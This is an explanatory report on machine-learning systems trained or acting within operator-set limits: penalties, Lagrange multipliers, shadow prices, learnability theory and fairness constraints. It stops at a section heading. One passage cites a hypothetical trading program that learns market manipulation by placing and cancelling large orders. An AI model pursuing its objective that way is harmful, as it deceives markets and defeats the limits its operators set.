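# Constrained AI: machine learning within limits set by its operators, and what those limits cost

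## What is a constrained AI system, and who sets its limits?

Constrained AI is a loose name for machine-learning systems that adjust their parameters or choose their actions only within limits set by a person or an organisation. Examples include a trading program that may not place orders above a certain size and a chatbot whose every answer must fit a given form. Their builders mostly expect the limits to make the systems easier to manage, but also to have some drawbacks. How far either expectation holds depends a good deal on the kind of limit.

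### A cooling plant, as an illustration

Suppose a plant cools a hall full of computers, and the company that runs it, its operator, wants software to set the pump speed. Running the pumps faster keeps the hall cool but uses more electricity.

To predict the effect of a pump speed, the software uses a model, which is a formula that takes the outdoor temperature and the pump speed and gives a predicted hall temperature and power draw. The formula contains numbers that nobody knows in advance, such as how many extra kilowatts the plant draws for each degree of heat outdoors. These numbers are the model's parameters, and training is the procedure that finds them. A program runs the formula over last year's records, compares the predictions with what happened, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process.

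In supervised learning, a system learns from records that already contain the right answer. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain what the European Union's AI Act covers, describe this method alongside reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and receives a numerical reward that measures how well it did. Language models are first trained by a third method, in which they predict the next piece of a text, so the text itself supplies the answers.

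An objective is the quantity that the system has to make as small or as large as possible, which for the plant is electricity use. The Commission distinguishes a system's objectives, which are internal to it, from its intended purpose, which is what the provider means people to use it for. The plant exists to keep computers running, but it would use the least electricity with its pumps switched off. So the operator adds a limit that the hall must not get warmer than 27 degrees.

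Suppose that at noon the model predicts 100 kilowatts and 28.5 degrees with the pumps at 40 percent speed, 120 kilowatts and 26.5 degrees at 55 percent, and 150 kilowatts and 25 degrees at 70 percent. On the objective alone, 40 percent wins. The limit rules it out. The other two speeds make up the feasible set, meaning the choices that meet every limit, and the better of them is 55 percent. At that hour the limit costs 20 kilowatts. (What a slightly looser limit would save, per degree, is its shadow price.)

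Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, write the general problem as minimising f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ ε. In the plant, x is the pump speed, f the power draw, g the hall temperature and ε the 27-degree limit. In deep learning, their own field, x usually stands for the model's parameters, so training itself has to search for parameters that satisfy the limit. The formula therefore covers both halves of the definition above, a machine that adjusts itself and a machine that acts.

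Training does not change the 27, which makes it a setting rather than a parameter. Training estimates parameters from records, so better records may correct a wrong one. They cannot correct a wrong setting, because a person chose it. Engineers also choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the size of the model or the size of each adjustment in training. These affect what the system learns but don't impose any condition that the result has to meet.

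### A phrase without a fixed meaning

Neither "constrained AI" nor "bounded AI" has a standard definition, and writers use these and similar terms for quite different things. Mateusz, in the 2025 post *Bounded AI might be viable*, means a system that can have large effects, but only within a chosen domain and subject to further constraints there. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) describes business software in which a language model proposes actions and ordinary code determines which of them go through. *Bounded Autonomy* (Schraagen, 2024), a chapter on military AI, holds that every system's autonomy is bounded, in which case the phrase does not distinguish one kind of system from another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses "bounded" for an AI that only approximately picks the best option.

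In this report, a constrained AI system is a machine that learns or chooses within a limit somebody set. A machine that doesn't learn or choose is fixed-rule automation. For example, a traditional plant controller speeds up the pumps when the hall passes 26 degrees because a person wrote that rule, along with every other rule it follows. The Commission does not count systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons" as AI. In the constrained plant, a person sets the limits and the trained model decides what happens within them. The distinction is not entirely clear, since the Commission does count early medical expert systems as AI. Human experts supplied all the knowledge in those systems, but the systems drew their own inferences from it.

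Limits that nobody chose fall under bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's term for the way people decide with imperfect information and finite mental capacity, as United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* summarises it. The "bounded" AI in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* is an example. It reliably rejects an option only when another beats it by more than some margin λ, and that margin describes a weakness in the machine, not an operator's policy. The two kinds of limit can look alike from outside. If a program stops calculating after five seconds, its operator may have set it to stop or it may have run out of memory, and it is constrained in the sense used here only in the first case.

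Narrow AI differs from constrained AI. A narrow system can do one kind of task, but it isn't necessarily limited in how it does it. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, describes a hypothetical program that is trained only to trade well and learns that it does better by placing large orders and quickly cancelling them, which is market manipulation. The program is very narrow, but without further controls its behaviour is unconstrained. By contrast, a general-purpose assistant that may read a calendar but not send mail can do many kinds of task but is limited in the actions it may take. Mateusz's definition requires limits on both tasks and actions.

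### Who sets the limits

Operators often configure limits that somebody else set. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Australian research agency CSIRO, sorts constraints by origin. Regulatory constraints come from law. Institutional constraints come from the organisation's own roles, workflows and approved sources, and normative constraints come from professional judgement, such as a teacher's idea of what a good answer looks like. Technical constraints come from the system itself, such as the amount of text a language model can take in at once. Under the working definition, technical constraints count only where somebody chose the limit.

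Researchers working with partners on school assessment, care planning and the prediction of financial distress found that human experts could change only the institutional constraints, so an operator has less freedom than the word "operator" suggests. Some limits were also unwritten. Marking guidelines are on paper, but a teacher's sense of how much evidence shows that a pupil has understood may not be, and somebody has to put it into words before software can apply it. Written limits can be faulty too. An audit office's staff, working with the model, exposed inconsistencies in the office's own assessment criteria, which then needed fixing.

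For AI agents, systems that take actions in pursuit of a task, *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) traces the limits to the mandate the agent received and to every party whose hard boundaries bind it. The paper also allows a fully autonomous agent to bind itself by its own commitments, which fall outside the definition used here. Its condition that limits change only through explicit approval is still worth keeping, because if the plant's software could raise its limit from 27 to 29 by itself, the operator's limit would not constrain it.

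### Where a limit acts

Some limits apply to a model's structure. The operator might require a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, to be no more than four questions deep so that an engineer can read it. *SaDe* (2021), a paper on models that provably satisfy given conditions, calls constraints on a model's structure "syntactic" and constraints on its behaviour "semantic". It also warns that restricting structure secures only a limited and ad hoc set of behaviours. For example, a tree short enough for anyone to read may still recommend stopping the pumps.

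Limits on training restrict the values the parameters can take. The operator could require that the predicted hall temperature never falls as the weather gets hotter, or could freeze all parameters once the plant goes live. The AI Act's definition allows AI systems to keep learning in use, which the Commission calls adaptiveness, but does not require it. If a system does keep learning, its operator needs a rule about what that learning may change. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* lists such limits alongside limits on what an agent may perceive and do.

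An output limit restricts the answer a model gives, for example to a pump speed between 30 and 80 percent. An action limit applies after the model has answered, when a separate controller refuses any command outside the range. Trading firms use action limits. FMSB describes price collars, maximum order sizes and position limits that sit outside the AI and check its output before anything reaches the market. These checks are called gateway controls. The two kinds of limit can use identical numbers, but they differ when the model malfunctions, because a limit inside the model may fail along with it.

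Resource limits cap the time, memory or computation a system can use. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a model meant to run on a user's own device, which is not released if it exceeds its limits on memory or latency (the delay before an answer).

### How strong a limit is

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) expresses a limit as a quantity c that should stay at or below zero. In the plant, c is the hall temperature minus 27. The review describes hard, probabilistic and soft levels of safety. The soft level includes both limits on an average and mere penalties, which are worth separating. Language models require another level, weaker than all of these.

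| Strength | Condition | In the cooling plant |
|---|---|---|
| Always met | c ≤ 0 at every moment | The hall never passes 27 degrees |
| Met with a stated probability | Pr(c ≤ 0 throughout) ≥ 1 − δ | On any day, the chance of no breach at all is at least 99 percent |
| Met on average | E[total cost] ≤ d | The expected number of hours above 27 degrees is at most d per day |
| Merely discouraged | None; a charge joins the objective | Each degree above 27 counts as extra kilowatts |
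| Merely requested | None | An instruction asks a language model to keep the hall cool |

The middle rows of the table are easy to confuse. Brunke and colleagues state the probability for each moment, while the table uses the stricter version, which covers a whole run. If each hour had an independent 99 percent chance of staying within the limit, the chance of a breach at some point in the day would be about one in five. A limit of one hot hour a day on average permits a hot hour every day. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a well-chosen limit on an average can imply the probabilistic one, but the two are not equivalent. If the expected number of hot hours per day is at most 0.01, the chance of any hot hour that day is at most 1 percent. But a plant that has ten hot hours on one day in a hundred also meets the 1 percent limit, even though its average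 is 0.1, ten times the 0.01 allowed.

A penalty gives a weaker guarantee than any of these. If the penalty adds 10 kilowatts to the score for each degree above 27, the slow pump speed from the noon example scores 100 plus 15, which beats 120, so the software exceeds the limit. At 20 kilowatts a degree, the slow speed scores 130 and the software stays within the limit. The operator cares about 27 degrees but has to guess how large a penalty will enforce it. *SLP-ProbHard* (2026) states that penalties cannot in general guarantee zero violation. On accountability, Ramirez and colleagues add that raising the limit is a visible change, while lowering the penalty relaxes the requirement just as surely but can pass for routine tuning.

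When a limit is only stated in a prompt, nothing enforces it except the model's tendency to follow instructions. Sohail and Haider complain that many AI systems with access to software tools rely heavily on such prompting. In their own design, code filters the permissions regardless of what the model outputs. Xu and colleagues define a constraint broadly enough to include anything that "guides, restricts, or evaluates" a system, so guidance alone qualifies. This report counts such guidance as a limit only in a loose sense.

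Hard limits are not always possible. A controller can refuse a pump command every time, but the hall's temperature also depends on the weather and on machinery that breaks. In random environments, the probability of a violation can rarely be cut to zero, according to *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022). Hard limits also need an accurate model of the surroundings and make the system somewhat overcautious, and *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends them where a single violation would be catastrophic, such as a car crash. Soft methods need no such model, since the agent learns about safety from experience. Most research on safe reinforcement learning uses soft methods, according to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A finding that "constraints" have few drawbacks may therefore concern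 limits that the system could break.

### Two claims, and several kinds of efficiency

One general claim about limits is that they make learning more tractable and its results more predictable. The essay *Engineering as Constraint Design* puts this most bluntly, arguing that once people define what a system must never do, the rest of it can behave predictably. The underlying idea is sensible, since fewer permitted options mean fewer to search and check. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), on how to build a reasoned argument that a system is safe, gives the example of a system declared safe for text-only inputs from internal sources when used by authorised employees. Testers can concentrate on those conditions, provided that something keeps the system within them. FMSB similarly observes that trading models with less constrained objectives may produce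 outputs whose rationale is hard to interpret.

These arguments are not based on measurements, though. A system may also be tractable without being predictable, or predictable without being tractable. Ramirez and colleagues, who favour constraints, concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve and that a model may satisfy a constraint on its training data but violate it on new data. Predictability is also a matter of degree. An operator who knows that the pumps will run between 30 and 80 percent knows the worst case but cannot say what the pumps will do at three o'clock.

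The other claim is that limits reduce efficiency. The fair measure is how much efficiency the system loses compared with the same system without the limit, all else equal. Efficiency can mean performance at the task, which for the cooling plant is the electricity saved. It can also mean the amount of data needed for training, the computing needed to train and run the model, or the work that people have to do. Another meaning is the energy the software itself uses, which is easy to confuse with the electricity it saves in the plant.

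A limit can help on one of these counts and hurt on another. *A more efficient use of AI* (2026), a short essay on business software, recommends letting an ordinary program call a language model only at chosen points. This makes the results more predictable and reduces computing, since smaller, cheaper models suffice, but it adds design work because somebody must know what they are building before they build it. The way a limit is imposed also matters. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven training runs to halve a network's parameters by adjusting a penalty, while a method built for constraints can do it in one. Saving energy also doesn't necessarily save labour. Google's data-centre operators said that carrying out an AI system's cooling advice by hand took too much effort, and *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) gives that complaint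 as the origin of the automatic version.

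## Why would a limit cost performance, and when is it free?

The argument that limits cost something fits in a sentence: a limit takes options away, and the best of a smaller set cannot beat the best of a larger set that contains it. If X is everything the system could choose, F is the feasible set within it and f is the objective to make small, then

min f(x) over F ≥ min f(x) over X.

If the best choice overall already meets the limit, the two sides are equal, and the limit is slack and doesn't reduce performance. Otherwise the limit is binding and reduces performance by the difference between the two sides.

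### The price of a cap

Suppose the cooling plant also chills water, and x is the water's temperature in degrees. The chillers work harder when the water is colder and the fans work harder when it is warmer, so the plant draws the least power somewhere in between. Say it draws 100 + 2(x − 12)² kilowatts. Without a limit, the software sets the water to 12 degrees and the plant draws 100 kilowatts.

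Now the operator caps the water temperature at 9 degrees, perhaps to keep the air in the hall dry. The best permitted setting is 9, the closest to 12, and the plant draws 100 + 2 × 3² = 118 kilowatts, which is 18 more than it would without the cap.

The standard way to find out what a looser cap would save is to turn the limit into a charge. The Lagrangian adds to the objective a charge of λ kilowatts for each degree above the cap, and gives the same amount back for each degree below it:

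L(x, λ) = 100 + 2(x − 12)² + λ(x − 9), with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed λ, L is lowest where its slope is zero, so 4(x − 12) + λ = 0, or x = 12 − λ/4. Raising λ from 0 to 4 moves the best setting from 12 to 11, and raising it to 12 moves the best setting to 9, the operator's cap. That last value of λ is called the multiplier, and it is the shadow price of the cap: near 9 degrees, loosening the cap saves about 12 kilowatts per degree. A cap of 9.1 should therefore save about 1.2 kilowatts. Direct calculation gives 100 + 2 × 2.9² = 116.82, a saving of 1.18.

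| Cap (degrees) | Best setting | Power (kW) | Cost of the cap (kW) | Shadow price (kW per degree) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 132 | 32 | 16 |
| 9 | 9 | 118 | 18 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 108 | 8 | 8 |
| 11 | 11 | 102 | 2 | 4 |
| 13 | 12 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The rate of saving at a given cap is accurate only for small changes. Raising the cap from 9 to 10 saves 10 kilowatts, not 12, because the rate falls as the cap rises. With the cap at 13, the software picks 12, as it would with no cap, so raising the cap further saves no power.

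*Resilient Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon, 2023) describes the same pattern more generally. It treats the lowest achievable loss as a function of how far the operator loosens each limit. That loss never rises as the limits loosen, and when the function is convex (bowl-shaped), the multipliers give its slope. The slope steepens without bound as a limit tightens toward the point where no model can meet it.

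Their proposal is to choose which limits to loosen by how much loosening each would save. The operator states how much harm loosening does, and the method loosens each limit until the added harm equals the added saving. If the plant's operator puts the harm of raising the cap by u degrees at 2u² kilowatts, raising it further adds 4u kilowatts of harm per degree and saves 12 − 4u. The two are equal at u = 1.5, so the cap rises to 10.5 degrees and the plant draws 104.5 kilowatts. The method hardly changes a limit if loosening it would save little, and it loosens an impossible limit until some model can meet it.

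This makes sense when nobody knows the right level beforehand. Hounie and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that should ignore some rotation, though no one can say how much. It makes less sense for a legal maximum. The operator has approved a formula for the harm but may never have looked at the 10.5 degrees it produces.

No formula gives the shadow price in a learned system, but a program can estimate it. *Learning Samples Importance* (2026) tests such estimates on FLORA-Bench, a benchmark of workflows for AI agents. A model predicted multipliers for limits on data points it had not been trained on. When the experimenters imposed those limits, the objective tended to worsen more where the predicted multiplier was larger, though the paper describes the relationship as weaker on this benchmark.

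### What training misses

Everything so far compares the true best choice with the limit to the true best choice without it. Training finds neither. It picks whatever model did best on the records it had, and the gap between that model and a perfect one has two main parts:

excess error = (best model available − perfect model) + (trained model − best model available),

where each name stands for that model's error on new cases. The first bracket is approximation error, which is what the model cannot express. A straight line cannot follow a curve however many records there are. The second is estimation error, or what the model misjudges because its data are limited. (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, separate out a further part, optimization error, for a search that fails to find the best fit to the records it has.)

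A limit removes models, so approximation error either rises or stays the same. Estimation error tends to fall, because fewer models are left that fit the records by coincidence. If the true relationship satisfies the limit, approximation error need not rise, and the limit can make the trained system more accurate.

Suppose the plant draws 1 extra kilowatt for each degree of heat outdoors, and a few records give an estimate of this figure that is right on average but has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 kilowatts. About 31 percent of such estimates are negative, which would mean the plant needs less power as it gets hotter. An engineer who knows this is wrong requires the estimate to be at least zero. The limit replaces every negative estimate with zero, which is closer to 1, and leaves the others unchanged, so it cannot do any harm here. The average squared error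 drops from 4.0 to 2.4.

| Average squared error | Few records | A hundred times as many |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4.0 | 0.04 |
| At least 0 (correct) | 2.4 | 0.04 |
| At least 2 (wrong) | 2.6 | 1.0 |

With plenty of data, the correct limit stops mattering because the estimate almost never falls below zero anyway. The wrong limit, in the bottom row, also helps when records are few, because a consistent error of 1 is better than an erratic error of 3 or 4. With a hundred times the data, the same limit makes the error 25 times as large as it would be with no limit. A test on a small dataset can therefore make a wrong limit seem useful.

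The engineer's limit came from knowledge of the plant and needed no records to enforce, but many limits in machine learning can only be checked against data. For example, checking that a classifier makes at most 5 percent errors on a minority group requires records of that group, which may be few. For such limits, Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, find a trade-off among the amount of data, the richness of the model and the strictness of the limits. Scarce data favour simpler models, as usual, but also looser limits, because a high shadow price magnifies any error in the sample.

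In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) illustrate this by looking for the smoothest polynomial that passes within a fixed distance of every point in a noisy sample from a sine wave. To satisfy the limit at the outliers, the curve had to bend towards noise. They then capped every multiplier at 1.3, which amounts to letting the curve exceed the allowed distance with a penalty of 1.3 per unit of excess. That loosened the limit at a small fraction of the points, and the curve became smoother and generalised better.

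### Learnable without limits, learnable with them

A system might also need more records to learn within limits. Researchers usually study this question using the probably approximately correct (PAC) learning framework, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A class of models is PAC learnable if, for any tolerance ε and any failure probability δ, some number of records is enough to pick a model whose expected loss is within ε of the best in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number must not depend on the distribution the records come from.

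In *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) also require the chosen model to nearly meet the limits. It may exceed a limit on an average by at most ε, and it must satisfy a limit on individual cases in all but a fraction ε of them. They call a class that meets this requirement as well PACC learnable, with the extra C for "constrained".

Their main theorem is that a class of models is PACC learnable exactly when it is PAC learnable. The number of records they require is proportional to

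(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the class is. The formula for learning without limits is the same. Halving the tolerance takes four times the data in either case. Each limit does need its own supply, though, so a limit on errors for one group takes that many records from the group.

The theorem compares the trained model with the best model *within* the limits, so it doesn't cover the performance lost because of those limits. A plant with its water capped at 9 degrees still draws 118 kilowatts. The theorem guarantees only that finding the 9-degree setting takes roughly as many records as finding the 12-degree setting would have taken without the cap.

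It also assumes that the losses are bounded, the class has a finite VC dimension, and the records are independent draws from the same distributions that the system will encounter in use. And the learner has to solve the constrained problem exactly on its sample, which is the hard part in practice.

A small example by Chamon and colleagues shows that even an exact solution can be wrong. The better of two candidate models meets two limits exactly. In any sample, chance error pushes it slightly over one limit if the average noise is positive and over the other if it is negative. A learner that enforces the limits strictly on the sample therefore rejects the better model with probability one and chooses the other, which has twice the loss (1/8 against 1/16). More records don't help. Loosening the sampled limits by about the size of the sampling error makes the better model acceptable again, and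 that is enough under the 2020 definition, which only requires the loss to be no more than ε above the optimum. The equivalence therefore still holds for limits like these, though the simple learning rule that was supposed to achieve it fails.

When a limit must hold in every individual case, a learner that has only a sample can underestimate how much the limit reduces performance. Boero and colleagues give the example of choosing a number θ as close to 1 as possible without exceeding any possible value of x, which lies between 0 and 1. Since x can come arbitrarily close to 0, the right answer is 0. The learner instead picks the smallest x it has seen, which breaks the limit on some unseen cases. If x is spread evenly, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/N for N records. If values near 0 are extremely rare, it can shrink like 1/log N, so squaring the number of records only halves it. Boero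 and colleagues call the 2020 notion of learnability weaker than their own because it does not rule out this kind of underestimate.

### When no price gives the right answer

For most modern models, training cannot find the exact solution that the theorem relies on. A neural network's loss is a non-convex function of its parameters, with many separate local minima. Ordinary training usually finds a good one anyway, but when limits are added, it may not even find parameters that meet them.

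The usual way around this is to minimise the Lagrangian by ordinary training for the current λ, correcting λ as training goes on (the next section describes how). This works for the water cap, where the minimum of L for a given λ is 100 + 3λ − λ²/8. That minimum is highest at λ = 12, where it equals the true answer, 118. In a non-convex problem, the highest minimum may fall short of the true answer, and the shortfall is called the duality gap.

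Ramirez and colleagues use an example with a single variable. The task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some level. If the level is 0.5, the solution is x = π/6, where the cosine is 0.866. But no value of λ makes the Lagrangian lowest at π/6. For any λ below 1 it is lowest at π/2, which breaks the limit, and for any λ above 1 it is lowest at 0, where sin x is well below the limit and the cosine is 1. At λ = 1 it is lowest at both 0 and π/2, with a value of 0.5, so the duality gap is 0.866 − 0.5 = 0.366.

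The 0.5 corresponds to a system that tosses a coin to choose between the two ends. Its average sine and average cosine are both 0.5, so it meets the limit on average but breaks it half the time. This is why several earlier methods return a random mixture of models instead of one model. Elenter and colleagues object that a mixture requires storing a growing collection of models and makes decisions harder to explain.

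Richer models make the problem smaller. Chamon and colleagues show that the duality gap is at most

(1 + sum of the shadow prices) × M × ν,

where M measures how sharply the loss responds to a change in the model's output, and ν measures how far a single model can be from imitating a blend of several. A large neural network can imitate blends closely, so ν is small. The shadow prices here belong to a slightly tightened version of the problem. The bound is therefore weakest for expensive limits, which are the ones an operator would most like to know about.

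A small gap in value doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets its limits. Elenter and colleagues trained a classifier on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, under limits on how much its output could change with a person's gender or race. After accuracy had settled, the model still violated at least one limit in 85 percent of the training steps they plot, so stopping at an arbitrary step would usually have produced a model that violated a limit. They also prove that a sufficiently rich model, trained to the best multipliers, comes close to meeting every limit without mixing if the losses are convex in the model's output and certain other conditions hold.

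*AL-CoLe* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) instead changes the penalty, adding a term to the Lagrangian that grows with the square of the violation. Under certain conditions, this closes the duality gap and so removes a fixed shortfall in the earlier guarantees that no amount of data could remove. On COMPAS, the final model was slightly more accurate than the one from the ordinary Lagrangian, and the share of predictions that changed when the person's recorded gender was switched fell from 7.6 to 1.5 percent. Some of the conditions concern the curvature of the problem at its solution, which is hard to check for a real network, so researchers typically assume these conditions hold.

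The most recent theory is less tidy than "learnable without limits, learnable with them". Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, point out that closing the duality gap calls for a very large class of models while learning from limited data calls for a small one. Their solution is to let the class grow as records accumulate. They show that the best achievable loss is then always learnable. Finding a single model that achieves it within the limits is harder, and a leftover violation may remain that more data cannot remove. It vanishes if the Lagrangian's minimum, plotted against λ, has no kink at its highest point. (The cosine example has such a kink, at λ = 1.)

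Rahimi and colleagues also argue that the number of records needed always depends on the distribution they are drawn from, even in earlier results worded as if it did not. Those results assume that some model can meet the limits by a margin, and the size of that margin depends on the data. An operator who knows only the size of the model therefore cannot work out how many records are needed to meet a limit.

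### What a fair measurement needs

In theory, a limit can reduce performance a lot, leave it unchanged or even improve it, so researchers have to measure its effect by comparing a system that has the limit with one that doesn't. Both systems need the same kind of model, the same data, the same amount of computing and the same tuning effort, because the effect of any other difference would be counted as part of the limit's effect.

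Fairness research shows what happens otherwise. One early method adjusts a finished classifier's decisions until error rates match across demographic groups, and hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on it. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, checked those claims with thousands of model evaluations on several tabular datasets. Applying the old adjustment to the most accurate classifier available matched or beat every other method they could feasibly test, at every balance of fairness and accuracy. They attribute the apparent progress to two errors. Earlier comparisons started from different models without the limit, so a method could look better only because its starting model was better. They also compared methods that enforced the limit to different degrees, and a method that enforces it less will naturally seem to lose less accuracy.

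Studies can avoid the second error by measuring performance at several limits and plotting the results as a curve. In the table for the water cap, the loss ranges from 0 to 32 kilowatts depending on the cap, and a study that tried only 13 degrees would report that caps don't reduce performance. A curve shows where the limit starts to reduce performance and how fast the loss grows after that. Each point should also record how well the system kept to the limit on new data, because the measured loss is too low if the system breaks its limit in use.

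Whether a limit appears to reduce performance also depends on which kind of performance the curve shows. Chamon and Ribeiro trained an image classifier that was 93.5 percent accurate on ordinary test pictures but got none right once an attacker had altered them slightly. Limiting its error under attack made it more robust but less accurate on ordinary pictures. A study that tested only ordinary pictures would have found the loss in accuracy and missed the gain in robustness.

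Tuning effort is the easiest of these conditions to neglect. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 percent. They tried 20 fixed penalties, spread over six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target exactly. The closest one that met the limit overshot it and gave 74 percent accuracy. A Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty during training, was tried with the same 20 values as step sizes. It hit the target with 15 of them and reached 84 percent accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed penalty that worked. A researcher who tried only the 20 penalties would have blamed the limit for a ten-point loss in accuracy that was due to the method of enforcing it.

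## How are limits built into a model and its training?

To enforce a limit, engineers can add a fixed penalty to the training objective, use a penalty that is adjusted automatically during training, choose a type of model that cannot break the limit, or correct each of the model's outputs. Penalties only make violations less likely. The last two methods can ensure that the limit holds even for untested inputs.

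### A fixed charge

To use a fixed penalty, the engineer picks a weight, which is the amount added to the objective for each unit of the limited quantity, and then trains as usual. For the plant that draws 100 + 2(x − 12)² kilowatts to chill its water to x degrees, the right weight for a 9-degree cap is the cap's shadow price, 12 kilowatts per degree. A weight of 10 gives 9.5 degrees, which breaks the cap, while a weight of 16 gives 8 degrees and uses 14 kilowatts more than the cap requires.

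Nobody knows the shadow price before solving the problem, and it changes when the plant changes. If worn fans turn the 2 in the formula into a 3, a charge of 12 gives 10 degrees instead of the 9 the operator still wants. This is the main practical reason Ramirez and colleagues give for stating limits directly. An operator can keep the same limit when the model changes, but a penalty weight is meaningful only relative to the objective it is added to. The weight's effect is also hard to predict, and an operator with several limits has to choose all the weights together.

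Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a network in which they wanted to use only half the parameters. Raising the penalty weight a thousandfold cut the share in use from 84.5 to 25.3 percent, so the right weight lay between the two extremes. Training accuracy was at least 99.96 percent in all seven runs, so the example does little to support their claim that overshooting the target hurts performance. It mainly shows that searching for the right weight wastes training runs.

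Some solutions can't be reached with any weight, as in the cosine example from the last section. A plot of the best achievable objective against the level of the limited quantity shows why. The best solution for a fixed weight is the point where a straight line, with a slope set by the weight, first touches the curve as the line moves up from below. That point is never on a stretch that bulges upward between two lower ones. To check for such a stretch, the engineer would have to find the curve near the limit, which is the problem the weight was meant to solve.

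A penalty on only the excess over the limit can avoid this problem. In the cosine example, a penalty of 2 per unit of sine above 0.5, with no reward for going below it, gives the correct answer the lowest total loss. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties of this kind from their criticism. However, researchers often penalize the square of the excess, which leaves a small excess in place. With a penalty of 10 kilowatts per squared degree, the water settles at 9.5 degrees, and with a penalty of 100, at about 9.06.

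A fixed penalty doesn't guarantee that a neural network will stay within the limit on its training records, let alone on new ones. The penalty adds very little computing to a single training run, and most of the extra computing comes from repeated runs.

### A charge that adjusts itself

A program can search for the right charge while it trains the model. After each training step, it updates the multiplier:

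λ ← max(0, λ + η(g(x) − ε)).

Here g(x) − ε is the amount by which the model currently exceeds the limit, and η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the model breaks the limit, falls when there is room to spare, and never goes below zero. For the water cap, start at λ = 0 with η = 2, and suppose that each training step finds the best setting for the current λ:

| Round | λ | Water temperature | Excess over 9 degrees |
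|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 9.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 10.5 | 9.375 | 0.375 |

The excess halves each round and λ approaches 12, so the engineer doesn't have to guess the shadow price. The engineer still has to choose η, but a range of values will work because η affects only how training approaches the answer. A bad choice can still keep training from reaching it. With η = 8, the water alternates between 12 and 6 degrees forever.

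In the classification test with the 70 percent target, described earlier, the multiplier settled at 1.83, in effect a weight that the grid had skipped. The nearest fixed weights on either side, 1 and 2.15, had produced average probabilities of 54 and 75 percent.

The cosine example is harder because plain updates either oscillate or stop at one end of the range. Ramirez and colleagues found the correct answer at every level they tried, but only after damping the updates by making the charge respond to the present excess as well as the accumulated past excess. Damping adds a setting to tune.

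In two timed comparisons, a run with a multiplier took only 1.6 and 5.2 percent longer than one with a fixed penalty. If the multiplier never stops growing, it often means that no model can meet the limit.

The method is designed to meet the limit only on the training records, and with a large network it may not do even that. Training estimates how far the model exceeds the limit from small batches of records, so the multiplier is updated from noisy estimates and may never settle.

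### What can be said for fixed charges

Ramirez and colleagues list the replies that a defender of penalties could make. They fully accept one, that a penalty describes a preference with no natural threshold better than a limit does. The others are that penalties fit existing training software, that they often work well enough, that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and that a limit met in training may not hold in use.

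They reply to the last point that penalties have the same weakness. On oscillation, they say that a fixed penalty only shifts the difficulty to choosing its weight. They also think that working "well enough" is no defence when the requirement is non-negotiable.

The claim that penalties often work well enough has experimental support. In *An Analysis under a Unified Formulation of Learning Algorithms with Output Constraints*, Song and Lee (2024) broke existing methods into three choices and tested the combinations. The choices are how to turn a broken rule into a number that training can reduce, which of the model's possible answers to check, and how to combine the resulting penalty with the ordinary loss.

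One of their tasks was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The rules were logical ones, such as that if sentence A implies sentence B, then B cannot contradict A. Without the rules, the model was 65.1 percent accurate and had a violation rate of 20.8 percent. The researchers then added a fixed penalty for breaking the rules, based on softened logic, which treats probabilities as degrees of truth. The violation rate fell to between 2.0 and 4.7 percent, depending on which answers they checked, and accuracy stayed between 65.2 and 65.4 percent.

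A multiplier that started at zero and could only rise did much worse on this task, leaving violations between 20.2 and 22.7 percent. It may have risen too slowly to have any effect, as happened with the smallest step sizes in the classification test.

Violations therefore did fall from about 21 to about 2 percent, but only on one task and with some of the combinations. With a cruder signal that recorded only whether an answer broke a rule, one fixed penalty left violations at 24.7 percent and lowered accuracy to 63.3 percent. On semantic role labelling, which marks who did what to whom in a sentence, the ranking reversed. The rising multiplier produced the lowest violation rate of any combination, 5.7 percent compared with about 20 without rules, while fixed penalties with the same softened logic left the rate between 14 and 22 percent. On an artificial translation task, some combinations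 raised violations from 29 percent to more than 98.

Song and Lee's own method removes the part of each training adjustment that would undo progress on the other goal. It had the lowest violation rate on the inference task, 1.2 percent, with 65.2 percent accuracy. No combination eliminated violations on any of the tasks. Song and Lee trained only the last two layers of a small language model, so the results may not carry over to large models.

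### Forms that cannot break the limit

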